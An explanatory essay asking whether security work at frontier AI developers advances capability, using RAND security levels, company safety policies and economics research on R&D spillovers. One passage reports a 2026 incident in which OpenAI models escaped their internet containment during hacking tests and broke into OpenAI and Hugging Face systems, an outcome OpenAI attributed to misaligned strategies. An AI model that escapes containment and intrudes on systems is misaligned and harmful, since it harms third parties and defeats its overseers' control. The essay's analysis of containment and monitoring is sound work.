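# Does securing frontier AI also advance it? Spillovers between security work and capability work at AI developers

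## Security work, capability work and how they could affect each other

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Capability work is the research and engineering that makes models better or makes better models arrive sooner. Security work aims to stop theft, sabotage and unauthorised access, including unauthorised access by the developer's own models. Both depend on the same computing clusters and much of the same software, so one can speed up or slow down the other. For example, security work may speed up capability work if researchers adopt a tool that security engineers built, but slow it down if researchers have to wait for someone to approve their access. No published study appears to have measured the overall effect.

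The answer matters most to people who want AI to be safer, because they usually favour strong security at the labs. *AI security*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, recommends the field for three reasons. Thieves could strip a stolen model of its safeguards, an AI system with goals its makers did not intend could copy itself elsewhere, and rival states would struggle to agree to stop racing if neither could check what the other was running. But many of the same people also want more time before very powerful systems arrive. If security work speeds up development, it reduces that time, and the case for it weakens.

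Whether security work speeds up AI development is a separate question from whether faster development is bad. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) sets out one argument against slowing down, which is that a slowdown now could make progress more abrupt later because computing power would keep accumulating while research stood still.

### What a developer protects

Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, get more attention than any other asset. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, built its study of lab security around the weights because they are the product of everything else the developer paid for, including training. Published estimates put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's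 architecture and enough chips to run it.

Weights are also easier to guard than the other assets. They run to terabytes, so an outgoing copy is conspicuous, and most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the whole file. But an engineer can memorize an architecture, and many engineers need to know it. The same is true of algorithmic insights, the findings about how to train better models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) addressed this harder problem separately for RAND in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) also named training datasets and AI hardware as possible targets for intruders and insiders.

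AI developers have lost both models and knowledge. RAND counted at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* reports that a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed design details, and that a former Google employee was charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

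How much protection model weights need depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and defined five security levels for protecting the weights. Developers and policymakers now use these levels as a common scale.

| Level | What a system at this level can likely stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
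| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers, capable groups that are not trying hard |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (RAND claims only that this is plausible) | The handful of operations such states care about most |

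Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. RAND warned that SL4 demands "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than lower levels, and in 2024 it judged SL5, which keeps weights on a completely isolated network, to be out of reach. The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would withstand any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They argued most about the controls they expected to reduce productivity and collaboration substantially, and their estimates of how much these controls would slow research varied widely.

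### Where security work ends

Company policies often cover security together with two other kinds of safety work, neither of which is security work in the sense above. Alignment training changes what a model tries to do. Misuse safeguards limit what an authorised customer can get out of the model, for instance by making it refuse to help with a weapon.

The companies make roughly the same distinctions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers and treats weight security (in eleven of the policies) and deployment safeguards (in all twelve) as separate elements. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separately lists safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model, and security controls. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according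 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after an incident that makes these distinctions harder to maintain.

In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it responded by quarantining the weights of the model chiefly responsible, delaying its frontier training runs, tightening access to weights and building more isolated sandboxes, the closed computing environments where a model can act without reaching other systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs.

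OpenAI's repair work included both security and alignment measures. OpenAI at first understood the episode mainly as a security issue, but *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A workable test for security work is whether a measure would still help if the model kept trying to get out. A sealed sandbox and tighter access to weights would, so both are security work. The extra alignment training that OpenAI also started is not, because it works by making the model less inclined to try. Monitoring of the model's written reasoning, to which OpenAI said it would devote significantly more computing power, can be either. It is security work when it is used to catch and stop a model that is breaking out, and alignment work when researchers use its findings to retrain the model.

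Alignment training can raise capability quite directly, because a model that does what people want is more useful. Counting it as security work would therefore credit security with a large benefit that security engineers had little to do with.

### Three meanings of "capability advance"

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert opinions on taking jobs at AI companies, describes advancing capabilities as making AI systems better at some specific skills. In the plainest sense, this means a model can do something new or do an existing task more reliably.

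A developer also advances when its research speeds up, even if its current model doesn't change. Several companies' policies include thresholds for how much AI itself speeds up research. METR's December 2025 comparison of these policies quotes OpenAI's highest threshold, which a model can meet by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping that up for several months. Google DeepMind's was vaguer and referred to progress accelerating substantially from historical rates. Research can also speed up for reasons other than AI. If a security team rebuilds the system that schedules experiments and the queue gets shorter, research goes faster too, though on a much smaller scale.

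More efficient operation means that the same model gives the same answers using less computing power. It affects capability indirectly, if the developer makes the business decision to use the freed chips for training or put the extra revenue into the next model.

A single control can affect these differently. A cap on how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights slows theft. It might also raise the cost of serving customers without changing the model's skill. Reports that security "helped" or "hurt" development mean little unless it is clear which of the three the speaker means.

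The relative importance of the three has also changed. 80,000 Hours guessed in 2024 that training larger models on more data contributed most to progress, and that work done after the initial training mattered less directly. By the summer of 2026, the runs that OpenAI was delaying were reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which a model that has already learned from text practises tasks by trial and error and is scored automatically. Those runs take place partly inside sandboxes, and containment is a security concern, so the two kinds of work may well overlap more now than in 2024.

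### Five entries in the account

The ways in which security work could affect capability reduce to five:

*net effect = reuse + learning by staff + incentive to invest − diversion − friction*

Reuse happens when code, infrastructure or data made for security is also used in capability work. OpenAI runs models in sandboxes for both training and testing, so a sturdier sandbox built to contain a model could also be a better place to train one.

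Security work can also affect capability work through what staff learn. An engineer who spends months tracing odd traffic on a training cluster learns how the cluster behaves under load, and brings that knowledge if they move to the team that runs the training.

Security can increase a company's incentive to invest in capability work, even if no tools or ideas pass between teams. A company that expects a rival to steal its next model has less reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and good protection restores some of that incentive.

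Diversion is the staff, computing power or calendar time that a developer takes away from capability work. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had temporarily slowed scaling, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, to bring its monitoring, alignment and security up to standard. Only part of that slowdown can be attributed to security, since it was also meant to improve alignment.

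Friction is the slowdown that remains once a control is in place. At SL3, for example, RAND recommends that people access the weights only through restricted software and that sensitive operations require approval from more than one person. A researcher who wants to try something on the full model has to work within these restrictions every time.

The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a sum, because reuse might be measured in engineer-hours, the incentive to invest in dollars and diversion in weeks, and nobody has a reliable way to convert between them. A checklist still prevents an argument from resting on one term alone. That mistake is easy to make because a two-week pause is much easier to see than an improvement in an engineer's judgement two years later.

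Whether one kind of work helps or hinders the other may also change over time. When a security specialist joins a research group, colleagues first lose hours explaining how training works, and any gain comes later. Security controls that slow researchers at first can also save time later. On 4 July 2026, a week before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal software service and knocked it out, and OpenAI had to rebuild it. A control that stopped the agents earlier would have annoyed some researchers in May, but it would have spared others the outage.

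That example also shows that whether security work seems to slow a lab down depends on the comparison. A lab that neglects security has breaches, which also take time. OpenAI's delayed training runs resulted from weak containment at least as much as from the decision to fix it. Almost any security work looks like a delay when compared with an imaginary lab where nothing ever goes wrong.

Company policies complicate the comparison further. Eight of the twelve that METR examined set conditions for halting development. In its policy, Google DeepMind recommended SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and SL4 for models that could replace any of its own AI research teams at similar cost, though it added that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together. If a developer honours a policy of halting until its security is adequate, finishing the security work removes an obstacle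 to its next model. That work speeds the developer up relative to a lab still held back by the same rule, but slows it down relative to a lab with no such rule. How much this matters depends on whether companies would actually stop.

### What 80,000 Hours concluded in 2024

80,000 Hours gives the best-known public judgement on this question in the same guide to working at frontier companies, which it revised substantially in August 2024. The text was still in place in September 2026. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up progress towards AI with transformative effects. It makes an exception for roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, including information security, safety research, governance and the design of company safety policies. It says these roles seem less likely than most to speed up progress, and that some might even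 slow it.

This claim is modest because, if nearly every job accelerates development, a job that accelerates it less than most can still accelerate it. The claim also covers four rather different occupations. The guide's example of a risk-reducing technique that arguably sped up the field is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. That is alignment work, so it is weak evidence about whether guarding a model's weights speeds up the field.

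The claim is also a judgement rather than a measurement. 80,000 Hours based it on three surveys of people it regarded as experts. For one of them, published as *Anonymous advice*, it approached 22 people and received 11 answers. It asked whether people should take jobs that advance capabilities, not how much security work advances them. One respondent did distinguish the direct effect of more efficient training from the indirect effect of encouraging others to spend more. Another listed security among areas that "may look today like capabilities" and expected expertise in them to become critical for safety. The respondents also disagreed about whether advancing capabilities is harmful.

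Information security work has changed since 2024. The 2024 text gives protecting model weights from theft as its example, while the 2026 review also includes containing a company's own AI systems. The review's summary lists two drawbacks, that the work becomes outdated quickly and that colleagues may lack security experience, and acceleration is not one of them. Guarding a weight server offers little opportunity to improve a model, but building the environments where models train and act offers much more, and the 2024 judgement was not made with that work in mind.

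## How economists define and measure R&D spillovers

80,000 Hours relied on expert opinion. Since the 1950s, economists have used data to answer a similar question: how much does one organisation's research and development (R&D) help others that did not pay for it? They call this help a spillover. None of the studies below covers a security team at an AI developer, but they offer a way to guess which teams could learn from each other, and they estimate the size of spillovers in other industries.

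### Borrowed ideas and underpriced tools

Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, a survey that first appeared in 1992, distinguished two effects that economists often conflate. In the first, a firm buys an input that has improved by more than its price has risen. For example, manufacturers made computers vastly better, but competition stopped them from charging for most of the improvement, so the gain went to the industries that bought the most computers. Griliches saw this as a flaw in price statistics, since adjusting prices properly for quality would attribute the gain to the computer industry.

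In other cases, researchers in one industry borrow ideas from researchers in another. Griliches suggested that makers of photographic equipment and makers of scientific instruments may buy little from each other but still benefit a great deal from each other's research because they work on similar things. He considered only this borrowing of ideas a true spillover. The economists Los and Verspagen call it a knowledge spillover and the underpriced input a rent spillover.

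Rent spillovers and knowledge spillovers can both happen inside an AI lab. Suppose security engineers build a sandbox that starts ten times faster than the old one, and the reinforcement learning team adopts it. That team gets a better tool without paying for it, which resembles a rent spillover. The gain is worth at most what it would have cost the team to build or buy an equally good sandbox. If the team's engineers also study the design and use the same trick to load training data faster, that is a knowledge spillover. Its value is much harder to limit, because they can apply the idea to problems the security team never considered. Reuse of code therefore looks mostly like a rent spillover, while learning by staff looks like a knowledge spillover. Teams in one company rarely charge each other, so economists usually lack even an inaccurate price to help separate the two.

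Shared machines need separate treatment. Griliches mentioned roads and airports, which help many firms at once but eventually become congested. A sandbox cluster that the security and training teams both use is similar, because one team has to wait when the cluster is full.

Where a benefit occurs also matters. *R&D and Productivity Growth at Industry Level*, which Griliches wrote with Frank Lichtenberg, distinguishes the industry where firms do research from the industry that uses the results. In his survey, Griliches added that an idea may have its entire effect outside the place where it originated. For example, a sandbox could fail to contain a model and still work very well for training. Whether a security project achieves its own goal is therefore a poor guide to its effect on capability.

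### Measuring who could learn from whom

Nobody can observe most borrowing of ideas directly, so economists estimate who is in a position to borrow. Adam Jaffe proposed the most widely used measure in 1986. He assumed that two firms working in the same technical fields are more likely to benefit from each other's results. For each firm, he took the share of its patents that fell in each patent class and treated the shares as a vector, or list of numbers. The proximity of two firms is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

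*proximity of i and j = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) ÷ (‖Tᵢ‖ × ‖Tⱼ‖)*

T is a vector listing the share of a firm's research in each field. The top of the fraction multiplies the two firms' shares in each field and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. The result is 0 for firms with no field in common and 1 for firms that divide their research in identical proportions.

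The same calculation works for teams, using shares of skill instead of shares of patents. The figures below are invented. Distributed systems are software that runs across many machines, and accelerator programming is writing code for AI chips. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from text.

| Team | Distributed systems | Accelerator programming | Machine-learning research | Access control |
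|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security platform | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Training infrastructure | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pretraining research | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

For the security platform and training infrastructure teams, the products are 0.25 for distributed systems and 0.04 for accelerator programming, which add up to 0.29. Both vectors have a length of √0.42, so the proximity is 0.29 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.69. For security and pretraining research, the products add up to 0.07 and the proximity is about 0.15. Training infrastructure and pretraining research have a proximity of about 0.42.

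The next step is to calculate how much outside research each team could draw on. For any one team, this pool is the R&D of every other team, weighted by proximity:

*pool for i = sum over every other j of (proximity of i and j × R&D stock of j)*

If the security team adds $10 million to its stock of R&D, the pool for training infrastructure grows by $6.9 million and the pool for pretraining research by $1.5 million. On these numbers, security work would help the engineers who keep training runs fast and stable much more than it would help the researchers who decide how to train. Some of the benefit might then pass from infrastructure to research, but Jaffe's measure doesn't count such indirect spillovers.

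The scores depend heavily on how the analyst defines the fields. Suppose "distributed systems" covers two skills, isolating programs from each other and moving data quickly. If the security team has only the first and the infrastructure team only the second, splitting the field lowers their proximity from 0.69 to about 0.10. Merging distributed systems and accelerator programming into one field instead raises their proximity from 0.69 to about 0.83, and more than doubles the score for security and pretraining research, to 0.33. The teams' work is the same in each case, so a single proximity score is very weak evidence unless the analyst defends the categories behind it.

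Proximity is also the same in both directions. A score of 0.69 covers what security and infrastructure engineers could each learn from the other, but only what infrastructure engineers could learn bears on whether security work advances capability. A high score does not show that anyone has learned anything. Learning depends on whether the teams talk and on the receiving team's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise and use knowledge produced elsewhere.

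### Separating useful ideas from lost customers

A pool of outside research is only a rough estimate of what a firm could learn from others, so economists test whether firms with larger pools do better. In Jaffe's results, as Griliches reported them, firms with larger pools had higher output and more patents but also lower profits and a lower market value. A plausible explanation is that firms with similar technology often sell similar products, so a firm may gain ideas from a competitor's research but also lose customers to that competitor.

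Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated technology spillovers from the loss of business to rivals by measuring the similarity between firms in two ways. They used patents to find firms with similar technology and sales by industry to find firms with similar products. Some pairs of firms were similar only in technology and others only in products, which let them estimate each effect with the other held constant. In their data on 705 American firms through 2001, technology spillovers outweighed the loss of business to rivals. They concluded that the social return to R&D, which includes gains and losses to other firms, was at least twice the private return to the firm that paid for it.

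A jump in demand for a technology can distort such comparisons, because every firm in the field may spend more on research and do better at the same time, even if none learns from the others. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax credits for R&D. When a state makes research cheaper, firms with laboratories there do more of it for reasons unrelated to the prospects of their technology. Economists can then measure how firms elsewhere in the same fields are affected. An outside cause used this way is called an instrumental variable.

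Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015, and sorted patents into 426 classes. The table gives their estimates of the percentage change in each outcome when the relevant pool of outside R&D grows by 1%.

| Outcome for the firm | Similar technology, ordinary regression | Similar technology, tax changes | Similar products, ordinary regression |
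|---|---|---|---|
| Market value relative to fixed capital | 0.32 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Patents, weighted by citations | 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Productivity | 0.24 | 0.29 | about 0 |
| Own R&D relative to sales | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With the tax changes, the estimated effect on market value falls by two-thirds. Lucking and colleagues thought the larger figure might be too high because good news for a technology raises every firm's value and research together. The effect on productivity doesn't shrink, so it is more convincing evidence that ideas spread between firms. The estimates were fairly stable over three decades, except during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004, when the estimated effect on market value was 48% larger than in the late 1980s.

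This difficulty is especially acute for an AI lab. Its security budget and the capability of its models have probably both grown for years because investors kept providing money. The two would therefore be closely correlated even if security engineers had never helped anyone train a model. A tax credit is also unlikely to raise one team's budget without changing those of other teams.

Lucking and colleagues estimate the social return to R&D at 58% and the private return at 14%. The gap between the two returns consists of effects on other firms, so the ratio of about four doesn't show that security work produces several times its visible value for the rest of the lab. If the security team's code helps the training team, the company keeps the benefit, so it counts toward the 14%. Economists who study whole firms add all such internal gains together and can't say which team produced them.

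Another of Bloom and colleagues' findings may carry over better. Smaller firms generated lower social returns because they operated more in technological niches, where few others could use what they learned. A security team that works mainly on access control also occupies a niche, while many more people could use what a team learns by building sandboxes for thousands of simultaneous model runs.

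### Research programmes inside drug companies

Studies of whole firms can't show what happens between teams, so the most relevant evidence comes from economists who gained access to internal records. Henderson and Cockburn (1996), in *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers*, used internal data from pharmaceutical firms to study what made drug discovery productive. They found that larger research efforts did better, partly because of economies of scale (each unit of research cost less or yielded more as the total grew) and economies of scope (varied projects were more productive together than apart). They attributed the gains from variety to knowledge that firms captured from their other projects and from outside the firm.

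In the earlier, 1993 version of the paper, Henderson and Cockburn used data on individual research programmes at ten major drug companies and found no increasing returns to scale for either firms or programmes. In the 1996 version, they reported an advantage of size. They attribute spillovers to diversified research in both versions, so that finding is better supported than the one about scale. According to the 1993 abstract, they could explain much of the persistent difference between firms by the slowly changing mix of projects in their portfolios, though less easily measured kinds of innovative skill also mattered.

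This is the closest analogue to an AI lab in the economic literature, because the knowledge passes between groups that share an employer. It makes spillovers between a lab's security and training teams more plausible. But drug programmes resemble one another far more than a security team resembles a pretraining team. Each looks for a compound that treats a disease, and its scientists use related chemistry and biology. On Jaffe's measure, many of them would probably score well above 0.15. The comparison is strongest for security and training infrastructure, where the skills overlap, and weak for security and the design of new training methods.

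A drug company's managers also choose its portfolio. Well-run firms may both maintain a varied portfolio and do better research, in which case some of the apparent benefit of variety comes from good management. Comparisons between AI labs could mislead in the same way, because a lab with excellent engineers may have both strong security and strong models even if its security work did not improve its models.

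Even in pharmaceuticals, economists know more about whether spillovers exist than about how they work. Furman, Kyle and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Public & Private Spillovers, Location and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* that researchers knew substantially less about the "micro mechanisms", such as how local spillovers were and whether those from public institutions differed in kind from those from private firms. A lab would need this kind of detail to decide where to seat its security engineers.

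### Government defence research and private spending

Research with a protective purpose could also affect other research by changing how much firms spend on it. When a government pays for more defence R&D, firms might spend less on their own R&D because the state has already done the work or hired away the scientists. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite effect, crowding in, happens if public research creates opportunities that firms pay to pursue.

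Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested this with data on industries in OECD countries, most of them rich, and on firms in France. They compared private R&D with the government funding that preceded it. Governments may favour industries that are already about to grow, so a simple comparison would mislead. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defence R&D as their instrumental variable, since military budgets respond to wars and politics more than to an industry's commercial prospects.

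Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that government-financed R&D crowds in private R&D, meaning that companies spend more on their own research when the government spends more. According to the abstract of their 2019 working paper, a 10% increase in government-financed R&D led to an estimated 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm. Private R&D also rose in the same industry in other countries, and the extra private R&D that resulted from defence funding raised productivity. ITIF (2019), an American technology policy think tank, cited a figure of 4.3% from the working paper for defence R&D specifically. The difference is too small to matter for AI labs, because comparing them with the industries in the study raises larger problems.

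Most importantly, a defence contract brings a company money from outside, while a lab's security budget comes out of the same funds as its training runs. Crowding out is therefore much more likely inside a lab than in the economy Moretti and colleagues studied, and a lab that spends 10% more on security shouldn't expect a 5% rise in capability research. The evidence would be more relevant if a government paid to secure a lab's data centres, since the lab could then keep its own money for research.

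The word "defence" can also mislead, because defence research is different from guarding a laboratory's secrets. Armed forces fund research on aircraft, materials and electronics, and most of it aims to make something new. The study shows that research with a military purpose can still have civilian benefits, but not that protecting research improves it.

### How far to trust the estimates

Economists have raised serious doubts about this literature. Griliches noted that case studies favoured successful inventions. His own famous case study, on hybrid corn, found benefits of about seven times the cost of the research. Readers took this to mean a 700% annual return when the correct figure was about 40%, and he admitted doing little to correct them. He also worried that studies finding no spillovers went unpublished, though his experience in the field convinced him that spillovers were real.

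Griliches also checked for spillovers by comparing firm-level and industry-level estimates of the return to research. If firms in an industry learn from each other, the industry-level returns should be higher, but the estimates he reviewed did not consistently show this. He suggested this may be because a firm's private advantage from research fades faster than the knowledge itself, so studies at the two levels don't measure quite the same return.

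Timing is another problem. Spillovers probably take longer to appear than a firm's own gains, because firms keep secrets and others need time to turn an idea into a product. Griliches distrusted studies in which the benefit appeared almost at once. If he was right, a lab that checks for gains a few months after a security project will mostly find the costs. A benefit that arrives after two years may also come too late to affect the models people were worried about when the project began.

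Spillovers can also distort estimates of what a firm gains from its own research. Eberhardt, Helmers and Strauss (2011) object in *Do Spillovers Matter When Estimating Private Returns to R&D?* that a large body of work on private returns uses a framework that ignores spillovers. When a firm benefits from another firm's discovery, its own research may appear to have produced the gain. Similarly, a security team could get credit for faster training that came from a better chip or an improvement published by a rival lab.

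More recent work still finds large spillovers. Dyevre (2023) used a model of economic growth to estimate that the decline in public R&D could explain around a third of the fall in American productivity growth between 1950 and 2017. He also found that smaller firms gained more from public research than large ones. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites estimates that £1 of R&D can generate between £5 and £20 in social value. That range is wide, given that economists have studied the effect for decades with public data.

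### What changes inside an AI lab

Knowledge should move more easily between teams in one company than between firms, because colleagues can read each other's code, attend the same meetings and ask questions without a contract. Estimates from separate firms may therefore be too low for teams within a lab. But a manager who expects a security project to help training can ask the training team to contribute to it. The lab has then planned and paid for part of the benefit, so less of it is a spillover. Some labs also restrict what each team can see. The studies of firms don't indicate whether, overall, these differences make spillovers larger or smaller between teams than between firms.

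Patents, the usual data for measuring proximity, are of little use here. Lucking and colleagues' patent data end in 2006, well before the methods behind today's models existed. Newer patent records would still miss whatever a lab keeps secret, and security teams have more reason than most to keep their methods secret, because attackers can study a published defence. A lab could build its own measure from code changes or job histories, but outsiders can't see those.

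Finally, much security work isn't R&D. A company that buys hardware login keys for its staff or switches on a well-known monitoring product becomes safer without discovering anything. If the invented team spends $8 million of its $10 million on such purchases, only $2 million belongs in the calculation, and the pool for training infrastructure grows by about $1.4 million instead of $6.9 million. Griliches raised this point more generally when he asked how much of the R&D in an area was "spillable".

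The share of security work that is real research probably rises with the level of protection. A lab can reach the lower RAND levels mostly with known controls and standard products. At SL5, engineers would have to invent much of what they need, and some of those inventions might help people who train models. But the higher levels also require the strictest controls, so the security work most likely to produce spillovers may also slow researchers the most.

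## Absorptive capacity and engineers who move between teams

A proximity score like Jaffe's measures only the opportunity to learn, and some organisations learn far more from the same opportunity than others. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal offered an explanation in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). They argued that R&D also makes a company better at using what other people discover, whereas economists had usually treated new information as its only product. For example, a drug company with its own chemists can read a rival's paper and see what to try next, which a company without chemists would struggle to do.

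Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, traced this ability mainly to what people already know about related subjects. They cited an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students learning their first language, partly because they had a better grasp of programming concepts. By the same logic, an engineer who works on model training and has built a secure system should get more out of the security team's work than a colleague who hasn't.

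### The 1989 equation

Cohen and Levinthal's model gives the knowledge a firm can use as

*z = M + γ(θ·ΣMⱼ + T)*

The table defines each symbol and adds a rough counterpart for a training team inside an AI lab.

| Symbol | For a firm | For a training team |
|---|---|---|
| z | Knowledge the firm can use | Knowledge the team can use |
| M | The firm's own R&D | The team's own R&D |
| γ | Absorptive capacity, the share of available outside knowledge that the firm can take in and use (0 to 1) | The same share for the team |
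| θ | The share of other firms' R&D that leaks out (0 to 1) | The share of other teams' work that the team can see |
| ΣMⱼ | The total R&D of the other firms in the industry | The total R&D of the lab's other teams, including security |
| T | Knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research | Knowledge from outside the lab |

Suppose a team's own research is 10 units, other teams' research is 40, θ is 0.5 and T is 0. Then 20 units of other teams' knowledge are available to the team. If γ is 0.1, it can use 2 of them, so z is 12. If γ is 0.4, it can use 8, so z is 18. The team has 50% more knowledge in the second case, although nobody has done more research.

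In the model, γ rises with M, because a team learns to learn by doing research of its own. An extra unit of the team's research therefore pays twice:

*gain from one more unit of own research = 1 + (rise in γ) × (θ·ΣMⱼ + T)*

If an extra unit of a team's own research raises γ by 0.02, the gain is 1 + 0.02 × 20, or 1.4. An extra unit of research by another team adds γ × θ, which is 0.2 when γ is 0.4. In *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, Leahy and Neary (2007) showed more generally that when learning from others takes effort, a firm's own research becomes more valuable and other firms' research becomes less valuable by comparison.

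This matters when a lab moves people from training to security. In the example, when one unit of research moves, the training team loses about 1.4 and gets back about 0.2. The team breaks even only if it also learns enough from the move to raise γ from 0.4 to about 0.44, a seemingly small increase. That figure assumes that all of the other teams' visible work is relevant to training. If only 15% is relevant, in line with the invented proximity score for security and pretraining research, γ would have to rise to about 0.72. Shared learning could plausibly make up for the training team's loss where the teams' work overlaps heavily, but rarely elsewhere.

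Leahy and Neary found two faults in the equation. It has a firm absorb the same share of outside knowledge however much of it there is. Cohen and Levinthal also assumed that the harder outside knowledge is to absorb, the more a firm's own research helps. Leahy and Neary pointed out that this can't be true at the extreme, because no amount of research helps with knowledge that is impossible to absorb. In their version, a firm's own research improves absorption only when the knowledge is neither effortless nor impossible to absorb. At a lab, a background in security wouldn't help a training team copy a password policy, which anyone can copy, or a defence the team isn't allowed to see. It would matter most for something like the internal design of a sandbox, which an outsider could understand with a few months of work.

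### Does doing research really make a company better at learning?

Cohen and Levinthal couldn't observe γ, so they looked for its effect on spending. If firms do R&D partly to learn, they should do more of it where there is a lot to learn and learning is hard. They used data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1977, and a survey in which R&D managers rated how relevant various sciences were to their industry. Basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science because nobody has tailored it to the firm's needs. As predicted, firms spent more on R&D in industries where managers rated basic science as more relevant, and the relevance of applied science had no such effect.

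Computer science was the exception among the applied fields. Companies tended to spend more on R&D where it was more relevant, much as they did with some of the basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that the field moved so fast that companies needed more research staff just to keep up. They also warned that a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer recognises which new results matter. Knowledge of how a lab trains its models probably becomes outdated quickly too, so a security engineer who learned it two years ago may have to relearn much of it.

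The study shows that companies spent as if they valued learning, but not that they learned. Absorptive capacity still became one of the most popular ideas in management research. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counts over 10,000 papers, chapters and books that cited it in its first 20 years.

A later study, *R&D/Returns Causality*, tested whether the theory reverses cause and effect, since some firms may do more research because they are better at it. Once the analysis allowed for such differences, absorptive capacity no longer had a significant effect, and firms that spent more on R&D were no better at benefiting from their rivals' work. But Leahy and Neary list studies that support the theory, including one of industries in thirteen OECD countries and one of pharmaceutical firms.

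The dispute is about whether a company can raise its absorptive capacity by spending more on research. It does not concern the simpler claim that people learn faster about things related to what they already know. The argument about learning by staff at an AI lab depends only on this simpler claim and on those staff using what they learn or passing it on.

### What the two sides could teach each other

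A security engineer can recognise an attack on a training cluster only if she knows what a normal training run looks like, including which machines exchange data, where the system saves copies of the weights and how often jobs crash without an attack. That knowledge would also help her find a faulty machine that is slowing a run down.

Researchers can learn from security as well. Security engineers build systems that keep programs from affecting one another and record who or what did each thing. A researcher who picks up these habits will find it easier to repeat an experiment under identical conditions, or to trace which change ruined it. A developer that rotates researchers into security, as Anthropic has done, might see this benefit when they return to research.

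Neither kind of learning spreads through a lab automatically. Cohen and Levinthal stressed that an organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' abilities. A group often relies on a "gatekeeper" who follows work elsewhere and translates it, but the rest of the group needs enough background to understand the translation. If only one member of a pretraining team understands sandboxes, her colleagues won't understand much of what she explains. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, add that when outside knowledge grows, those who can absorb very little of it may have no more reason to learn than before. Such a team could have good reason, from its own point of view, to ignore even excellent security engineering.

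Cohen and Levinthal also saw a danger in too much overlap in knowledge. People who all know the same things communicate easily but have little to tell each other. They thought partial overlap was best, because people can then understand each other and still learn something new.

### What happens when engineers change employers

Most evidence on how people carry knowledge comes from patents, which name their inventors and cite earlier inventions. An engineer who appears on one firm's patents and later on another's has presumably moved, and the citations show roughly whose ideas her new firm is using. Patent examiners add many of the citations, which makes them an imperfect record, but in large samples they match actual flows of knowledge fairly well.

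*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) traces citations to important semiconductor inventions and the careers of major patent holders. Knowledge stayed local in only a few regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and did so more where engineers often moved between local firms. Many other regions also had semiconductor firms close together, so proximity alone was evidently not enough. Seating a lab's security and training engineers on the same floor may likewise not be enough to spread knowledge between them.

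Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, measured how hiring an inventor changes how often the firm cites that inventor's earlier patents. They matched each patent an inventor had filed before changing jobs with a similar patent by someone who hadn't moved, then compared how the hiring firm's citations to each changed after the move. This difference-in-differences design controls for any lasting preference the firm had for the recruit's work. The control was necessary because hiring firms already cited their future recruits more often than the matched inventors.

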